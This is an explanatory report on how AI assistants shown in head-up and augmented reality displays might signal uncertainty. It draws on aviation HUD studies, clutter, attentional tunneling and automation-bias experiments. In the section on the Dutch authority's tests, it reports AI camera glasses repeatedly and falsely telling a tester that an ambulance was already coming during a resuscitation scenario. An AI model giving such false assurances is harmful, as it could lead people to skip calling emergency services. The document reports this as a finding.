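# How AI assistants in head-up and augmented reality displays should signal uncertainty

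## What is an overlaid assistant, and what can it be unsure about?

A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent display that puts information in the line of sight, as on a car's windscreen or a pane of cockpit glass, so that a driver or pilot can read a speed without looking down. A head-mounted display (HMD) is worn on the head, as with augmented reality headsets and smart glasses that have a screen. Augmented reality (AR) is computer imagery added to the user's view of the real world, often attached to real objects. An overlay is any imagery shown over the real scene, whether or not it is attached to an object. An overlaid assistant is an AI system whose answers and instructions appear in an overlay.

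AI systems that interpret camera images make mistakes, and they often have too little evidence for a firm answer. The designer of an overlaid assistant must therefore decide what the wearer sees in those cases. The overlay could show the answer and mark it as uncertain, show nothing, or hand the decision back to the wearer. The sensible choice depends on the device and on what exactly is in doubt.

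### Displays on vehicles and displays on heads

A vehicle's HUD is fixed relative to the cockpit, and most of what it has traditionally shown (speed, altitude, heading) comes from instruments rather than from a model interpreting an image. An HMD moves with the head, so cues can be placed on it in two ways. A screen-fixed cue stays in one place on the display, like a clock in the corner. A world-aligned cue stays on a real object, or keeps pointing at it, as the head moves. Aviation calls such imagery "conformal", and aircraft HUDs use it too, for instance to draw an outline over the real runway. World-aligned cues are much harder to get right on an HMD, because the device has to track both the object and the wearer's movements.

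Headsets and glasses also differ in how they show the real scene. Meta Quest 3 and Apple Vision Pro cover the eyes and show camera video of the surroundings with graphics mixed in, so an opaque graphic can hide a real object completely. Glasses with a see-through display let the wearer see the scene directly and add light to that view. In *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) treat immersive headsets as an upper bound on the spatial capabilities glasses might have. They also note that these headsets block the wearer's view, are heavy and can be worn only for short periods.

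They sort recent glasses into four groups. Camera-and-audio glasses, such as Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2, answer by voice. Glasses with both a camera and a display, such as RayNeo X3 Pro, can draw graphics over the scene they film. Light HUD glasses without a camera, such as Halliday G2, can show a line of text but give an assistant no picture of the scene. The fourth group is platforms for researchers and developers, such as Aria Gen 2.

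The market is young and lopsided. The digital-rights group EFF calls Meta the biggest maker and describes its display glasses as one of the products that went from niche to mainstream within about a year, while Hummel (2026), in *Why smart glasses threaten privacy of women and children*, reported in June that Apple and Google were developing similar devices. A good many "AI glasses" cannot draw anything, though. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, tabulate twelve representative products with release dates from September 2023 to June 2026, and six of the twelve have no display. These are the other six:

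| Glasses | Release | Display | Spatial awareness | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rokid AI Glasses | November 2024 | both eyes | not disclosed | several language models |
| INMO Air3 | November 2024 | both eyes | yes | GLM AI |
| RayNeo X3 Pro | May 2025 | both eyes | yes | Qwen |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | September 2025 | one eye | not disclosed | Meta AI |
| INMO GO3 | November 2025 | both eyes | not disclosed | GLM AI |
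| Snap SPECS | June 2026 | both eyes | yes | not disclosed |

A world-aligned cue needs spatial awareness, which here means sensing distances and the orientation of objects. Only three of the twelve products disclose having it. On the other three products with displays, an assistant can presumably show a sentence or a turn arrow in a fixed spot, but it is unclear whether it could keep an arrow on a particular object.

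*Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), gives a typical list of what these assistants do: they answer questions, describe the surroundings, recognise objects and text such as signs and menus, and give the next step on a route.

### From camera image to arrow

Suppose a technician isolating a leaking pump in a plant room asks the glasses which valve to close. Two identical handwheels sit side by side on parallel pipes, with small metal tags reading 12 and 13. The correct valve is 12. There are five steps between the question and a green arrow over the handwheel.

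Sensing comes first: the camera films the pipework, the microphone picks up the question, and motion sensors record how the head is turning. Recognition turns the images into things, here two valves and two tags with text on them. Reasoning joins those things to the request and to whatever else the assistant can consult, such as the plant's piping diagram, and produces an instruction to close 12. Placement works out where the arrow must go. The software estimates where the valve is in the room and where the head is, and from those two it calculates which spot on the display lies over the handwheel at this instant. Drawing puts the arrow there, and the last two steps repeat many times a second as the technician moves. (An assistant that shows only text in a fixed spot can skip most of the placement.)

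Zhang and colleagues write the whole loop as a single function, which in slightly simplified notation is

(y, s′, α) = F(o, s, q; B).

The inputs are o, the recent stream of images, sound, motion, gaze and so on; s, the system's working memory of the situation; and q, what the user wants, whether stated or inferred. B is the budget set by weight, power, heat, network and display. The outputs are y, the feedback to the wearer; s′, the updated memory; and α, any action the system takes itself, such as logging something or setting a reminder. The function has no separate output for uncertainty, so a designer who wants to show the wearer how sure the system is has to fit that into y, next to the instruction on the same small display.

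These steps take time. According to Yuan and colleagues, the glasses usually do light processing and leave heavy reasoning to cloud servers, because multimodal models (models that take in images as well as text) still need more computing power than wearable chips have. To save power, some designs also keep the main processor dormant while a small chip monitors for a wake word or movement. As a result, the image used for an answer is always a little old, and there may be parts of the last ten minutes that no model processed.

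### Four doubts about one valve

In the earlier example of the two handwheels, paint might cover part of one tag. The recognition model rates 12 as more likely, but 13 is still a real possibility. The assistant is therefore unsure what the object is, and the technician could probably resolve the doubt by leaning in or scraping off the paint.

Even when the tag is perfectly legible and the assistant identifies the right valve, the arrow can land on valve 13 because the software's estimate of the head's position is slightly off. This is doubt about where the object is, or more exactly about where the overlay sits relative to it. The gap between the two is usually called registration error. At a distance of two metres, an error of two degrees moves the arrow about seven centimetres, which is enough to reach the next handwheel if the pipes run close together. Reading the tag again would not help,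 since the first reading was correct. The technician can't tell a misread tag from a misplaced arrow, because both result in an arrow on valve 13.

There can be serious doubt about what the wearer should do even when it is clear which valve is which. Suppose the arrow now sits squarely on 12. If 12 is on the inlet side and the pump is still running, closing it can starve the pump and damage it, so the technician should stop the pump first. Whether to close the valve depends on the procedure, the state of the pump, and the technician's goal, which the assistant may have guessed wrongly from one short question. The camera may not show anything that would settle the matter.

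Finally, the assistant can be unsure whether its information is still current. A colleague may have rerouted the flow through line 12 since the camera last captured the panel, or the piping diagram may predate a refit. Zhang and colleagues list stale evidence and late feedback among the reasons a system with accurate components may not be useful. Staleness is particularly easy for the system itself to miss, because a model that was 99% sure of an image will still be 99% sure of the same image an hour later, even if the room has changed. Its stated confidence will not fall unless someone builds in a rule about age.

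A technician who follows the arrow relies on four answers: this is valve 12, the arrow is on it, closing it is right, and all of that still holds. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, given that the ones before it are right, then the chance that all four are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. Nearly one such arrow in five would be wrong in some way. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the 95% is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. The technician also could not tell from a bare "81%" beside the arrow whether to clean the tag, distrust the arrow's position, phone the control room or ask for a fresh look.

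### What changes when the answer lies over the scene

A phone chatbot that was unsure about the same valve might write that the technician should close valve 12 but check the tag first, because the photo is blurred. After reading this, the technician puts the phone away and has to find valve 12 unaided before closing it, which means looking at the tags.

An overlay removes the gap. It appears in the technician's line of sight to the valve, so the technician no longer has to search for the valve, and a carelessly placed label can cover the tag that would expose the mistake. The technician reads the overlay at a glance, perhaps with both hands on a wrench. It also competes with the task already under way, which can lead to what aviation researchers call attentional tunneling, in which people keep their attention on one display or task for so long that they miss important events elsewhere.

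An overlaid assistant also has little room to explain its doubts. The instruction "Close valve 12" takes three words, while the caveat "Paint hides part of the tag, which could read 13" takes ten. A chatbot has room for both, but on a display that shares space with the pipework, every extra word covers or crowds something real, so the caveat is the obvious thing to cut. Even if the caveat stays, a technician who has already seen the arrow may have a hand on the wheel before reaching the end of it.

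This reasoning is based on how the devices work and does not show how much harm the differences do in practice. It does suggest that an engineer's usual list of constraints is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues propose that designers maximise a system's usefulness within limits on delay, energy, heat, privacy risk and social disruption. Their formula has no separate limit on how much of the wearer's view or attention the feedback may take up, so designers will account for that burden only if they include it in their measure of usefulness.

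A wrong instruction is also harder to undo than a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that smart glasses users can retry a question that got an incorrect answer, but an unsafe instruction can affect the wearer and other people long after the moment that prompted it. In the valve example, the effects start as soon as the wearer turns the wheel.

### The Dutch authority's tests

In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which also supervises AI, advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use, after examining six models sold in the Netherlands. The tests took place in September and October, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), an account on the news site anoni.net. The account is mostly about privacy. It reports that bystanders could hardly notice the recording lights and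 that all the AI features sent their data to external servers.

The authority also tested two of the six models extensively in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake, according to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026). When a tester asked for advice on resuscitating someone, one pair of glasses replied several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called the emergency services. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026), a report from the news agency ANP, warns that the wearer may conclude there is no need to ring 112.

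Neither Dutch account specifies whether the glasses spoke this message or displayed it. Leudal.nieuws.nl uses the verb "beweerde" (claimed), and Hart van Nederland uses "antwoordde" (answered). Leudal.nieuws.nl adds that such glasses can sound convincing while the information is wrong, which hints at speech but may be only figurative. AP withheld the brands, so readers cannot look up whether that pair had a screen, and half of the products in Yuan and colleagues' table have none. The test is good evidence that an assistant on sale in 2026 can give and repeat a false assurance in an emergency. The accounts give no error rate, and it would be overreaching to treat the case as a finding about overlays.

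This mistake is hard to place among the four doubts. The glasses did not need to recognise or locate anything to avoid it, since no picture of a person on the floor can show whether somebody has phoned for help. The assistant made a false statement about the current situation, and it bore directly on what the wearer should do next. Unlike the painted tag, the statement did not need a probability. If the glasses can place calls, the software can check whether it placed one; otherwise, the assistant has no basis for the statement unless the wearer provides it.

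Other errors in the tests were more like the tag, with the glasses making mistakes when reading medicine leaflets and interpreting warnings of extreme weather. AP sees legitimate uses for the technology, above all for people with poor sight or low literacy, but these people would also find it hardest to check a misread leaflet for themselves.

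## Why do people miss events behind a head-up display?

A pilot who reads the airspeed from an instrument panel has to look down, refocus on something less than a metre away, find the dial, then look back up and refocus on the runway. A HUD removes the need for this, but it puts lines and numbers in front of the runway, where they can make things behind them harder to see and can hold the pilot's attention. Researchers have measured this trade-off for more than forty years, mostly in flight simulators. Hardly any of that work involved AI, and the displayed figures were usually correct, so the findings that apply to an overlaid assistant are those about the drawbacks of putting anything in the line of sight.

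### Less scanning, more clutter

Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, measured how quickly pilots noticed both display changes and outside events. Twenty-four licensed pilots flew a simulated cruise, followed commands to change heading, speed or altitude, and squeezed a trigger whenever they saw a helicopter hovering ahead. The symbols appeared either on a HUD, over the outside view, or on a screen about 65 cm away. With the HUD, pilots noticed new commands 0.71 seconds sooner and helicopters 0.66 seconds sooner.

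The researchers then added plausible items that the pilots did not need, such as wind and engine speed. With this clutter, pilots were slower to detect both commands and helicopters, whether the display was head-up or head-down. Dimming the unneeded items let pilots spot helicopters about as fast as they had with the short list of symbols, but it did not clearly help them read the instruments.

Overall, the HUD helped the pilots more than its clutter hindered them. But the helicopters appeared four times in every block of trials, so the pilots were watching for them, and the more worrying cases involve unexpected events.

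### Looking is not the same as attending

A pilot's eyes can point straight at the runway while the pilot is reading the altitude on the head-up display (HUD). *Attentional Limitations With Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Foyle and Johnston, 1993) starts from models of vision in which attention can be on the HUD or on the world beyond it, but not on both at once. If that is right, the pilot still has to switch attention between the two, even without moving the eyes. An eye tracker that records the direction of gaze would not detect the switch or the pilot's failure to make it.

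It is less clear what pilots switch their attention between. One explanation is that people focus on the nearer layer and filter out the farther one. Wickens and Ververs looked for this effect and found little sign of it. Their pilots seemed to divide attention between tasks (controlling the aircraft and watching for events) rather than between distances. In a headset, drawing the green arrow at the same apparent distance as the valve would solve the problem if depth were the only cause, but if attention follows the task, a technician absorbed in following the arrow could still miss a leak right next to it.

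At least three different failures can leave someone unaware of what lies behind an overlay. Clutter means that displayed items make other items, or the scene itself, harder to find or see. When a technician has to read a tag through a label, removing or dimming the label helps. Attentional tunneling, in which attention stays in one place for too long, can happen without clutter. A single absorbing arrow on an otherwise empty display could cause it, so thinning out the display may not help much, and something may have to interrupt the wearer. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. It can happen without a long fixation or an obstruction, and surgeons using AR guidance have missed findings in plain view. The natural remedy is to help the wearer expect the object. It is rarely possible to tell from a missed event alone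 which of these failures caused it.

### The obstacle on the runway

*Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (Fischer, Haines and Price, 1980) reports the best-known experiment in this field. Eight airline pilots flew 18 approaches with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments in a Boeing 727 simulator, in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear. On some approaches, an obstacle unexpectedly stood on the runway. Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it, and two of the eight never saw the obstacle when using the HUD.

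At a landing speed of 140 knots, an aircraft travels about 170 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds. The true effect may be larger, because the average presumably leaves out the two pilots who never saw the obstacle and so had no response time.

The same pilots flew more accurately with the HUD, both vertically and laterally, in every condition, including when the researchers deliberately shifted its symbols out of position. That was an early test of what AR researchers now call registration error. Someone looking only at flight paths would have concluded that the HUD was an improvement.

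Eight pilots is a very small group. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) point out in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* that Fischer and colleagues did not test statistically whether chance could explain the difference. An exact 95% confidence interval for two misses out of eight is about 3% to 65%. The experiment showed that a trained pilot can look through a HUD at an obstacle and not see it, but it gave almost no indication of how often that happens.

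### Pooled studies and the role of surprise

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that compared the same information head-up and head-down. Performance was better with HUDs on most tasks. The exceptions were following a flight path in cruise and detecting events on final approach, and the disadvantage on final approach appeared only when the event was entirely unexpected. The runway obstacle fits this pattern well.

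They also found that world-aligned imagery did better than other HUD imagery. This is probably because an outline that moves with the real runway draws attention to the runway, while a number floating in front of it does not. In *Display Compellingness*, Wickens and Yeh (2018) conclude from later work that such imagery reduces the difficulty of detecting unexpected events but does not remove it. The advantage did not appear in a simpler experiment with 20 pilots, in which Wickens and Ververs found no difference between symbols that matched the movement of the outside view exactly and a compressed version that matched it only partly.

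The finding about surprise is less certain. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues instead pooled raw miss rates from 25 simulator studies. They separated a pilot's first abnormal event (a "black swan") from later ones, which were merely uncommon. The table gives the share of events that pilots missed.

| | First, truly surprising event | Later event | Event outside the window | Event inside the cockpit |
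|---|---|---|---|---|
| With HUD | 37% | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| Without HUD | 48% | 28% | 27% | 51% |

Pilots with a HUD missed more of what happened outside, as in the earlier work. But the first two columns contradict Fadden and colleagues. Pilots with a HUD were worse at detecting the less surprising events and better at detecting the truly surprising ones, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues suspect that the comparison group explains this. Several of the studies without a HUD showed the route as a path through the air, called a "highway in the sky", on a screen down in the cockpit, which kept pilots from looking out of the window.

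That explanation is plausible, and the meta-analysis by Fadden and colleagues is the fairer comparison because each of its studies tested a HUD against a head-down display of the same information. But "only when the event is entirely unexpected" is probably too strong, and a HUD may not be harmless even when people have some idea of what might happen.

Surprise had a much larger effect than the HUD. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed largely the same set of studies and found that pilots missed 50% of first events outside the window and 23% of later ones, although all of these events were clearly visible. That gap is 27 percentage points, compared with nine for the HUD. They warn that pooling can mix in other differences between studies, such as pilot experience, and that many of the simulations had one pilot where an airliner would have two.

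### Overlaid or side by side

Aviation studies usually compare a HUD with a panel below the window. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) compared overlaid and separate displays more broadly, using 82 effect sizes from 17 studies. Overlays made people faster, without making them less accurate, when they had to combine the display with the scene. Separate displays made people more accurate when they had to concentrate on either the display or the scene and ignore the other.

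An overlay should help the technician match the instruction "close valve 12" to one of two handwheels, because this requires combining information from the display and the scene. But it could get in the way when the technician reads the tag to check whether the assistant is right, because this requires concentrating on the scene. So the same arrow may help the technician follow the instruction faster but make it harder to check. This is an inference from the general pattern, since the meta-analysis did not examine checking an assistant's answers.

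*Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) shows the second half of the pattern more directly. Students wearing a HoloLens 2, an AR headset, saw a map either over a landscape photograph or beside it. They answered some questions about the map, such as which of two mountains was higher, and others that required searching the photograph for a camouflaged soldier or vehicle.

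The 49 students in the analysis took an average of 7.90 seconds to answer with the map laid over the photograph and 7.45 seconds with the two side by side. With the overlay, they made more errors when searching the photograph, a difference of half a standard deviation, but fewer errors on questions about the map. The researchers made sure that the map never covered a target, so the students missed targets that were not hidden. Busier maps and busier photographs both made performance worse.

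The "real world" in this experiment was a flat picture, which the headset displayed about 32 cm behind the map. A real plant room has depth and movement that could make it easier to separate from an overlay. In fact, the overlay caused fewer errors on the headset than in the team's earlier experiment on a flat monitor, where the two layers were at the same depth.

The evidence that clutter makes people miss more events is weaker for car HUDs. In *Visual Complexity of Head-Up Display in Automobiles Modulates Attentional Tunneling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 62 drivers in a simulator had to keep to a speed limit while reporting which roadside lights went out. Without a HUD, they were 2.12 percentage points more accurate for lights near the centre of their view than for lights to the side. The gap was 0.14 points with a HUD showing only the speed and the limit, and 1.80 points with the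 fullest HUD.

Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of tunneling and recommend minimal HUDs. But more than half of the gap's initial shrinkage came from drivers' accuracy on the central lights falling from 93.07% to 91.87%, and the rest from better accuracy on the lights to the side. Total accuracy hardly changed between displays. The road was also empty, which Lee and colleagues think makes their estimate too low. The recommendation may well be right, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

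An overlay can also take attention away from other displays. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pilots’ Reactions to Different Types of Alerts When Using Head-Up Displays*, tested 12 captains in an Airbus A320 simulator. With the HUD, the captains held their angles more precisely but responded more slowly to two alerts shown on the cockpit's ordinary alert screen, an engine fire (3.98 seconds with the HUD, 3.57 without) and a landing-gear fault (5.42 seconds with, 4.69 without). They responded about equally fast with and without the HUD to a wind-shear warning, which the HUD displayed. However, every captain flew without the HUD in the morning and with it in the afternoon, so practice or tiredness could account for some of these results.

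### Aiming the head while flying

An HMD wearer may have to point the head at something to use the display, which a fixed HUD doesn't require. *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects flying. Eighteen military pilots in a simulator, with only grey cloud visible outside, kept the wings level by watching an artificial horizon. In two conditions, they also moved their heads to keep a drifting cross inside a circle. The circle was either 30 degrees across, as wide as the whole simulated display, or 1.5 degrees, about what aiming a weapon requires. A third condition had no aiming task.

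In a roll reversal, the pilot pushes the stick the wrong way and makes the bank steeper. Pilots made an average of 2.8 roll reversals per minute-long phase without aiming, 3.9 with the large circle and 4.9 with the small one. Dividing the reported t statistics by the square root of 18 gives large standardised effects of about 0.8 and 1.0 relative to no aiming. The increase with the large circle is surprising, since keeping the cross inside it took almost no effort and pilots managed it practically all the time.

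Partway through each run, the aircraft began to roll steadily to one side, slowly enough that a pilot in a real aircraft would barely feel it. Pilots stopped the roll at an average bank of 11.4 degrees without an aiming task, 14.3 degrees with the large circle and 17.9 degrees with the small one. The large-circle average was not significantly different from either of the others. During this phase, six of the 18 pilots made at least one reversal without an aiming task, 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one.

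The researchers also added about 54 extra crosses to the view in some runs, expecting the clutter to worsen performance. It had no significant effect on any measure of flying or aiming, although pilots found it irritating. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the target was easy to follow because it moved differently from everything else. Clutter should matter more when someone is searching for an object than when they are already tracking one, so this result does not contradict the headset experiment with the maps.

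The result is debatable as evidence of tunneling. Pilots did worse at one task when they also had another, which might happen with any second task on any display, and no condition put the aiming task somewhere other than the HMD. The paper also mentions a possible confusion of directions, since pilots had to move their heads in the same direction as the cross but push the stick in the opposite direction to a roll. The experiment does show that an easy alignment task can degrade performance on a more important one, even with the horizon in full view. A headset that makes its wearer hold an object in frame until the assistant becomes more confident would impose the same kind of task.

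### What makes a display "compelling"?

Pilots and researchers often call a display that holds attention "compelling". The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a review by Wickens and Yeh to make the term measurable. They define compellingness as a property of a display that draws attention away from other tasks and displays. They list realism, motion, colour, an immersive 3D view and a head-up position as features that might produce it.

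The definition allows for good effects. A fire warning should be compelling, and so should the main flight display when a pilot is in cloud. Attention becomes a problem when it lasts longer than the situation warrants, so judging whether a display is too compelling requires some model of how long people should look at it. In one example from the review, captains taxiing in poor visibility looked at an electronic map much more when it showed their own aircraft moving. Yet they taxied no worse, and they reacted no more slowly when the aircraft symbol failed, so they may have looked at the map more simply because it was useful.

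Across seven studies, pilots followed their route better with highway-in-the-sky displays that included a 3D picture of the terrain than with conventional instruments, but they missed more of the unexpected hazards outside, such as a blimp (52% against 28%). These displays were down in the cockpit, so a display can capture attention even when it doesn't overlay the outside view. Moving an assistant's output to the edge of the view would therefore not necessarily stop people from missing events.

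Realism can also make people trust data more than they should. In another experiment in the review, pilots saw weather images that could be up to 12 minutes old, and an image's sharpness did not indicate its age. Pilots with a sharper image flew on for longer into poor visibility, as if the extra detail made it safer to find a way around the storm. The review also cites evidence that realistic terrain makes people rely more on target cues that are sometimes wrong.

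Wickens and Yeh judge that the advantages of HUDs far outweigh the drawbacks, and that training is probably a better answer than new design rules. They also acknowledge surprisingly little research on compellingness, partly because a truly surprising event can surprise each pilot only once, so researchers get very few data points. They propose a rating scale for pilots to fill in after actively flying with a display. Ratings would be easy to collect, but a pilot who has missed something may not know it, so the scale could only supplement tests with real surprises.

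### The price of an uncertainty mark

A question mark next to the technician's arrow, or the words "tag unclear", can clutter the display like any other item. If it pulses or changes colour whenever the model's confidence shifts, it also has two of the features on Wickens and Yeh's list. Even an accurate uncertainty mark can therefore do harm, so it has to be useful enough to justify the attention it takes.

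A made-up example shows when uncertainty marks are worth the distraction. Suppose the assistant draws 1,000 arrows, 50 of them wrong, and its marks lead the technician to catch 20 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that something dangerous happens nearby on ten of the 1,000 occasions, and that the mark makes the technician nine percentage points more likely to miss it. In the pooled aviation data, an entire HUD made people nine points more likely to miss outside events, so this probably overstates the effect of one small mark. The marks would prevent 20 mistakes and cause about one extra missed hazard, which is worthwhile unless the hazards are far worse than the mistakes. If the technician has learned to ignore the marks and they catch only one wrong arrow, the same display is no longer worth the added risk.

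A mark is therefore most useful when it changes what the wearer does next. Wickens and Ververs advise designers to identify the minimum information each task needs and hide the rest. An assistant could do this by removing something else when the mark appears, or by changing the arrow instead of adding to it.

An uncertain warning can also help people notice events. Hooey and colleagues suggest that displays of nearby traffic or weather might reduce misses even when the information is very uncertain, because pilots detect events much better once they know such events can happen. They did not test this with an overlay. If it holds for overlays, an assistant that detects signs of a leak but cannot confirm it might help more by briefly prompting the user to look at the pipe than by showing its confidence as a percentage beside the valve.

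## What happens when an overlaid cue is wrong?

In most of the aviation studies the display was correct, and the harm came from what pilots missed around it. But an overlaid assistant will sometimes be wrong, for example by pointing its arrow at valve 13 instead of valve 12. The effect of that error depends on whether the technician reads the tag before turning the wheel. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately checking the evidence for it. In visual search, where someone has to find one object among many, the evidence is the object the arrow points to, which the person can plainly see. Researchers can therefore measure the bias quite directly by pointing a cue at the wrong object and counting how often people accept it.

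### How much time an arrow saves

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, start from a standard model in which people inspect objects one by one and stop when they find the target. With n objects, a search takes on average

a + nT/2

seconds. T is the time it takes to inspect one object and reject it, and the division by two reflects that people find the target, on average, halfway through. The constant a covers whatever does not depend on the number of objects, such as pressing a button and confirming that the candidate really is the target. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T.

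The numbers come from an earlier experiment by the same team. In a room with 32 objects, a perfect cue cut the average search from about 10 seconds to 5. That makes a + 16T = 10 and a + T = 5, so T is about 0.33 seconds and a is about 4.6. (The published paper gives T as 0.29 in one place and 0.33 in another, but only 0.33 fits the two equations.)

For a room with 48 objects, the model predicts 4.6 + 24 × 0.33 = 12.5 seconds without help and 4.9 seconds with a perfect cue, a saving of 7.6 seconds. In the new experiment, an arrow saved about 10 seconds. Warden and colleagues had asked participants to inspect the objects carefully, and they put T at about 0.40 seconds this time, which raises the predicted saving to 9.2 seconds. The model is still only a rough guide, because people can skip objects that are obviously the wrong colour and do not always recognise the target when they reach it.

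Nearly all of the 4.9 seconds that a search still takes with a perfect cue is the constant a, which includes the time spent on confirmation. Someone in a hurry has almost no searching left to cut, but can still save time by confirming less carefully.

### Arrows, maps and pictures

The new experiment had 56 participants, all students, wearing a HoloLens 2. Each sat facing a half-circle of 48 objects on the floor, a table and a shelf. The researchers had built every object from five coloured toy blocks and made many of them hard to tell apart. Before each search, the headset showed the target for five seconds. Participants then searched either unaided or with one of these cues:

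- a green world-aligned arrow pointing at the target
- a screen-fixed minimap of the room from above, with a yellow box around the target
- a screen-fixed picture of the target, which stayed in view but did not show where the target was

The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong in two of every 12 searches (17%) for the other half. In those searches, whether the cue was an arrow, a minimap or a picture, the room contained a lookalike instead of the target. The lookalike differed from the target in two respects, such as colour and shape, and the arrow or minimap pointed to it. The correct response was to select a blue block meaning "not present". The researchers warned this second group, partly in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable, but gave no feedback on their answers.

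The arrow made people fastest, with the minimap about two seconds behind. The picture made them slower than having no cue at all, but all three cues raised overall accuracy above the 65% that people managed unaided. In the group with imperfect cues, people chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 80% of the time when the picture was. The results when the cue was wrong looked very different:

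| Cue | Correct when the cue was wrong | Average time when fooled | Average time when not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 13% | 11.3 s | 41.0 s |
| Minimap | about the same as the arrow | 15.0 s | 38.3 s |
| Picture | 43% | 37.6 s | 52.1 s |

(One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the picture, but that is the error rate. The average of 13%, 13% and 43% is 23%, which matches the paper's figure for how often people overrode a wrong cue.)

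### Why the most helpful cue fooled people most

People using the picture could see the target while they judged a candidate. The picture didn't show the target's location, so they had to compare objects with it to do the task. People using the arrow could compare the object only with a memory several seconds old, or finish without comparing anything. Warden and colleagues think this difference in the confirmation step explains the result. They connect it to what automation researchers call the lumberjack effect: just as a taller tree falls harder, automation that helps more when it is right hurts more when it is wrong.

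They also suspect that a realistic arrow that seems attached to the world is especially compelling. Their own minimap is evidence against that. It was fixed to the screen, and people had to match its view from above to the room in front of them, yet they followed it about as blindly as they followed the arrow. The formal test compared only the arrow and the picture, but the averages for the arrow and minimap were nearly identical. Both of those cues give a location, so moving the assistant's arrow from the valve to a small map in the corner would probably not make the technician check more.

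Rejecting a wrong cue also took a long time. Under the search model, a person has to inspect every object to be sure that a target is absent, which takes a + nT, or 20 to 24 seconds depending on T. People who rejected the arrow took about twice that. Perhaps they searched the room a second time before trusting their own judgement over the arrow.

The valve is an easier case in one respect, because "12" is easy to remember and a clean tag identifies the valve at a glance. The blocks are more like two pumps that differ only in a small fitting. The researchers also excluded registration error by spacing the objects widely enough that the arrow could not seem to point at a neighbour.

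### When is the arrow still worth having?

The arrow was the best cue on average, even though it was right only 83% of the time. Weighted by how often the cue was right, overall accuracy was about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the picture, compared with 65% unaided. The arrow was also much faster. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, they would be less accurate with the arrow than with the picture once the arrow was right less than about 77% of the time, and less accurate than with no cue below about 68%. That assumption is doubtful, because people may grow warier as errors become more common. But the 68% figure is close to one from earlier automation research. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) cites that research as showing that help becomes worse than none below 70% reliability.

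These averages count all mistakes as equally bad. Compared with the picture, the arrow raised accuracy by nine percentage points in the five out of six searches where the cue was right, and lowered it by 30 points in the rest. Ignoring search time, the arrow is the better choice only if a mistake with a wrong cue is less than 1.5 times as harmful as a mistake with a right one. That may well be true in a warehouse. It is less likely in the plant room, where a technician who fails to find valve 12 can look again, but one who confidently closes valve 13 may shut down something else.

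A false cue can also do more harm than a missing one. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers click on tanks in pictures of grassland on an ordinary screen. Simulated AR icons marked the tanks with 25% to 100% reliability. When the icons were wrong, some participants saw tanks without icons and others saw icons over houses. The false icons hurt performance more. A false icon draws people's attention to something they then have to dismiss, while a missing one leaves them with the task they would have had anyway. Unreliable icons also hurt performance more at long distances, where checking is hardest.

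These differences showed up less in participants' ratings of trust and workload than in their performance. Monfort and colleagues suggest that soldiers might not notice how much the display's errors were affecting them. If so, asking users whether they trust an assistant is a poor way to find out how much its mistakes affect their performance.

### Two cues, one mistake

Warden's dissertation tests whether two cues work better than one. Some cues gave a general direction, using an arrow in the centre of the display or a minimap. Others marked the exact spot, for example with a small arrow above the object or a line leading to it from the centre of the display. Warden mainly compared single cues with pairs made up of one cue of each type. Different people searched natural scenes in each of three experiments, the first on a wide monitor, the second on a HoloLens 2 and the third in virtual reality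 while moving along a path. Everyone did one set of searches with perfect cues and another in which the cues were wrong 17% of the time. Unlike in the 2023 experiment, the real target was always present.

Pairs of cues made searches faster in all three settings. The gain was largest on the headset, where the average search time fell from 5.23 seconds with one cue to 3.96 with two. The headset can draw graphics only in a window 43 degrees wide, so a mark on the target is often out of view, and it helps to know which way to turn.

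The next table shows error rates with the imperfect cues, combining single cues and pairs.

| Setting | People analysed | Errors, cue right | Errors, cue wrong | Errors, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide monitor | 47 | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| HoloLens 2 | 33 | 3.3% | 51.0% | 24.8% |
| Virtual reality | 40 | 13.1% | 57.7% | 47.5% |

A wrong cue was worse than no cue in every setting. Warden concludes, by comparing right cues with wrong ones, that automation bias was strongest in virtual reality. Compared with unaided search, however, a wrong cue did the most harm on the headset, where it added 26 percentage points of error, the largest increase of the three settings. It added only 10 in virtual reality, where people made many mistakes even without a cue. The headset's narrow window may be the reason, since it hides other candidates unless people turn their heads.

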